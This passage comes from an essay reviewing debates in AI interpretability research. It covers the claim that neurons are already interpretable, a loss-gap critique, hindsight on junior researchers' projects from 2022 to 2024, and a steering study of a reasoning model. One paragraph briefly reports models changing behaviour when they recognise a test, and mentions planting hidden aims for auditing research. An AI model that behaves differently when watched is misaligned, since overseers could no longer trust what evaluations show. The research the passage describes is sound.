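The most confident defence of the older goal now comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its original evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model he had helped to study, where one neuron responded to both cats and cars and almost nothing in the last layer was interpretable. He blames weak tools and flaws in the model's design. He reports that in a model with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers can study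 neurons directly, without first using a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar case for language models. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons respond in one kind of context for one reason. testingthewaters found the work impressive but regretted that outsiders could not tell whether it applied to the laboratories' unpublished designs.

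A loss increase of 2.9% is small for this purpose, but Greenblatt's argument about the last few percent still applies. In the invented example, GPT-4 has a loss of 2.0 and GPT-3.5 has a loss of 2.1, so a 2.9% increase would raise GPT-4's loss by 0.058, more than half the gap between the two models. The weak activations could contain much of what makes the better model better. Even so, these November 2026 results make it harder to say that the ambitious programme has failed.

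### Hindsight and the projects of 2022 to 2024

The new evidence supports the critics most strongly on method. A trainee in 2023 could have compared a finding with the results of a simple prompt or probe, and DeepMind's account suggests that such comparisons would have redirected a large part of the field sooner. Beginners were not the only ones who left them out, since laboratories with far more resources did the same.

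The alternatives' record is weaker evidence about what newcomers should have studied, because some of the best proxy tasks did not exist yet. Nanda and his colleagues say that before 2025, apart from minor remarks, nobody had observed models changing their behaviour because they recognised a test. Good methods for planting complicated hidden aims in models are also recent. A beginner who had switched to auditing in early 2023 would have worked on much simpler faults in much weaker models, and that work might have become outdated as quickly as work on a circuit in GPT-2 small.

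Segerie's most general claim, that most juniors would have done more good elsewhere, remains untested. The 2025 and 2026 tests compare techniques, mostly used by experienced people at large companies. They don't compare beginners' work in interpretability with beginners' work in evaluations, governance or robustness. They also have no bearing on Wentworth's hard conceptual problems, for which there is no score.

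Some trainees adopted the pragmatic approach successfully, but in projects that the DeepMind team supervised. In one, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The researchers let the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The method needed little more than a comparison of predictions and a steering vector.

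Outsiders' ideas also still reach the laboratories. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described an improved version of Anthropic's lens for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. The new version came from a fellowship project, and one of its improvements first appeared in a LessWrong post.
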